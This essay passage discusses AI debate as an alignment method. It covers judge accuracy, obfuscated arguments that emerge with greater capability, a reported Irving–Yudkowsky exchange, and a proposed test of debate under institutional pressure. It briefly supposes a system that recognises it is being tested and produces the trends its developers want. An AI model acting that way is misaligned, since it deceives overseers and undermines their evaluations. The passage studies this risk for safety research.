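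However, equally skilled debaters don't help a judge who can no longer tell which of them is right. A new strategy might also appear only above some level of ability. For example, weak models may be unable to construct an obfuscated argument, so tests on them would miss the problem. A system that understands it is being tested could produce whatever trend its developers hoped to see.

The weight a favourable trend deserves therefore depends partly on how hard one expects the problem to be. Irving discussed this in August 2026 at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligent AI. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky began by suggesting that aligning superintelligent systems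 is beyond current human institutions, or anything much like them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Irving can disagree without claiming that debate is ready, because someone can believe that people are able to solve the problem and still think that no existing method solves it. Irving worked on the debate safety case, which acknowledges that its argument is weak with present techniques.

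A sharp fall in accuracy at a gap between judges and debaters that researchers can already test would count against debate for people on both sides. Steady accuracy would be less decisive. It should encourage someone who shares Irving's view, but someone who shares Yudkowsky's could reasonably expect debate to fail at a wider gap. They could also expect the failure to come from the institutions using debate rather than from debate itself, since a company in a hurry may skip the source checks, hire careless judges or stop training too early.

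To test part of this concern, the research group could give its instructions to a team that had no part in designing the method, along with a tight deadline and a fixed budget. It could then measure how much accuracy the team's judges lose.
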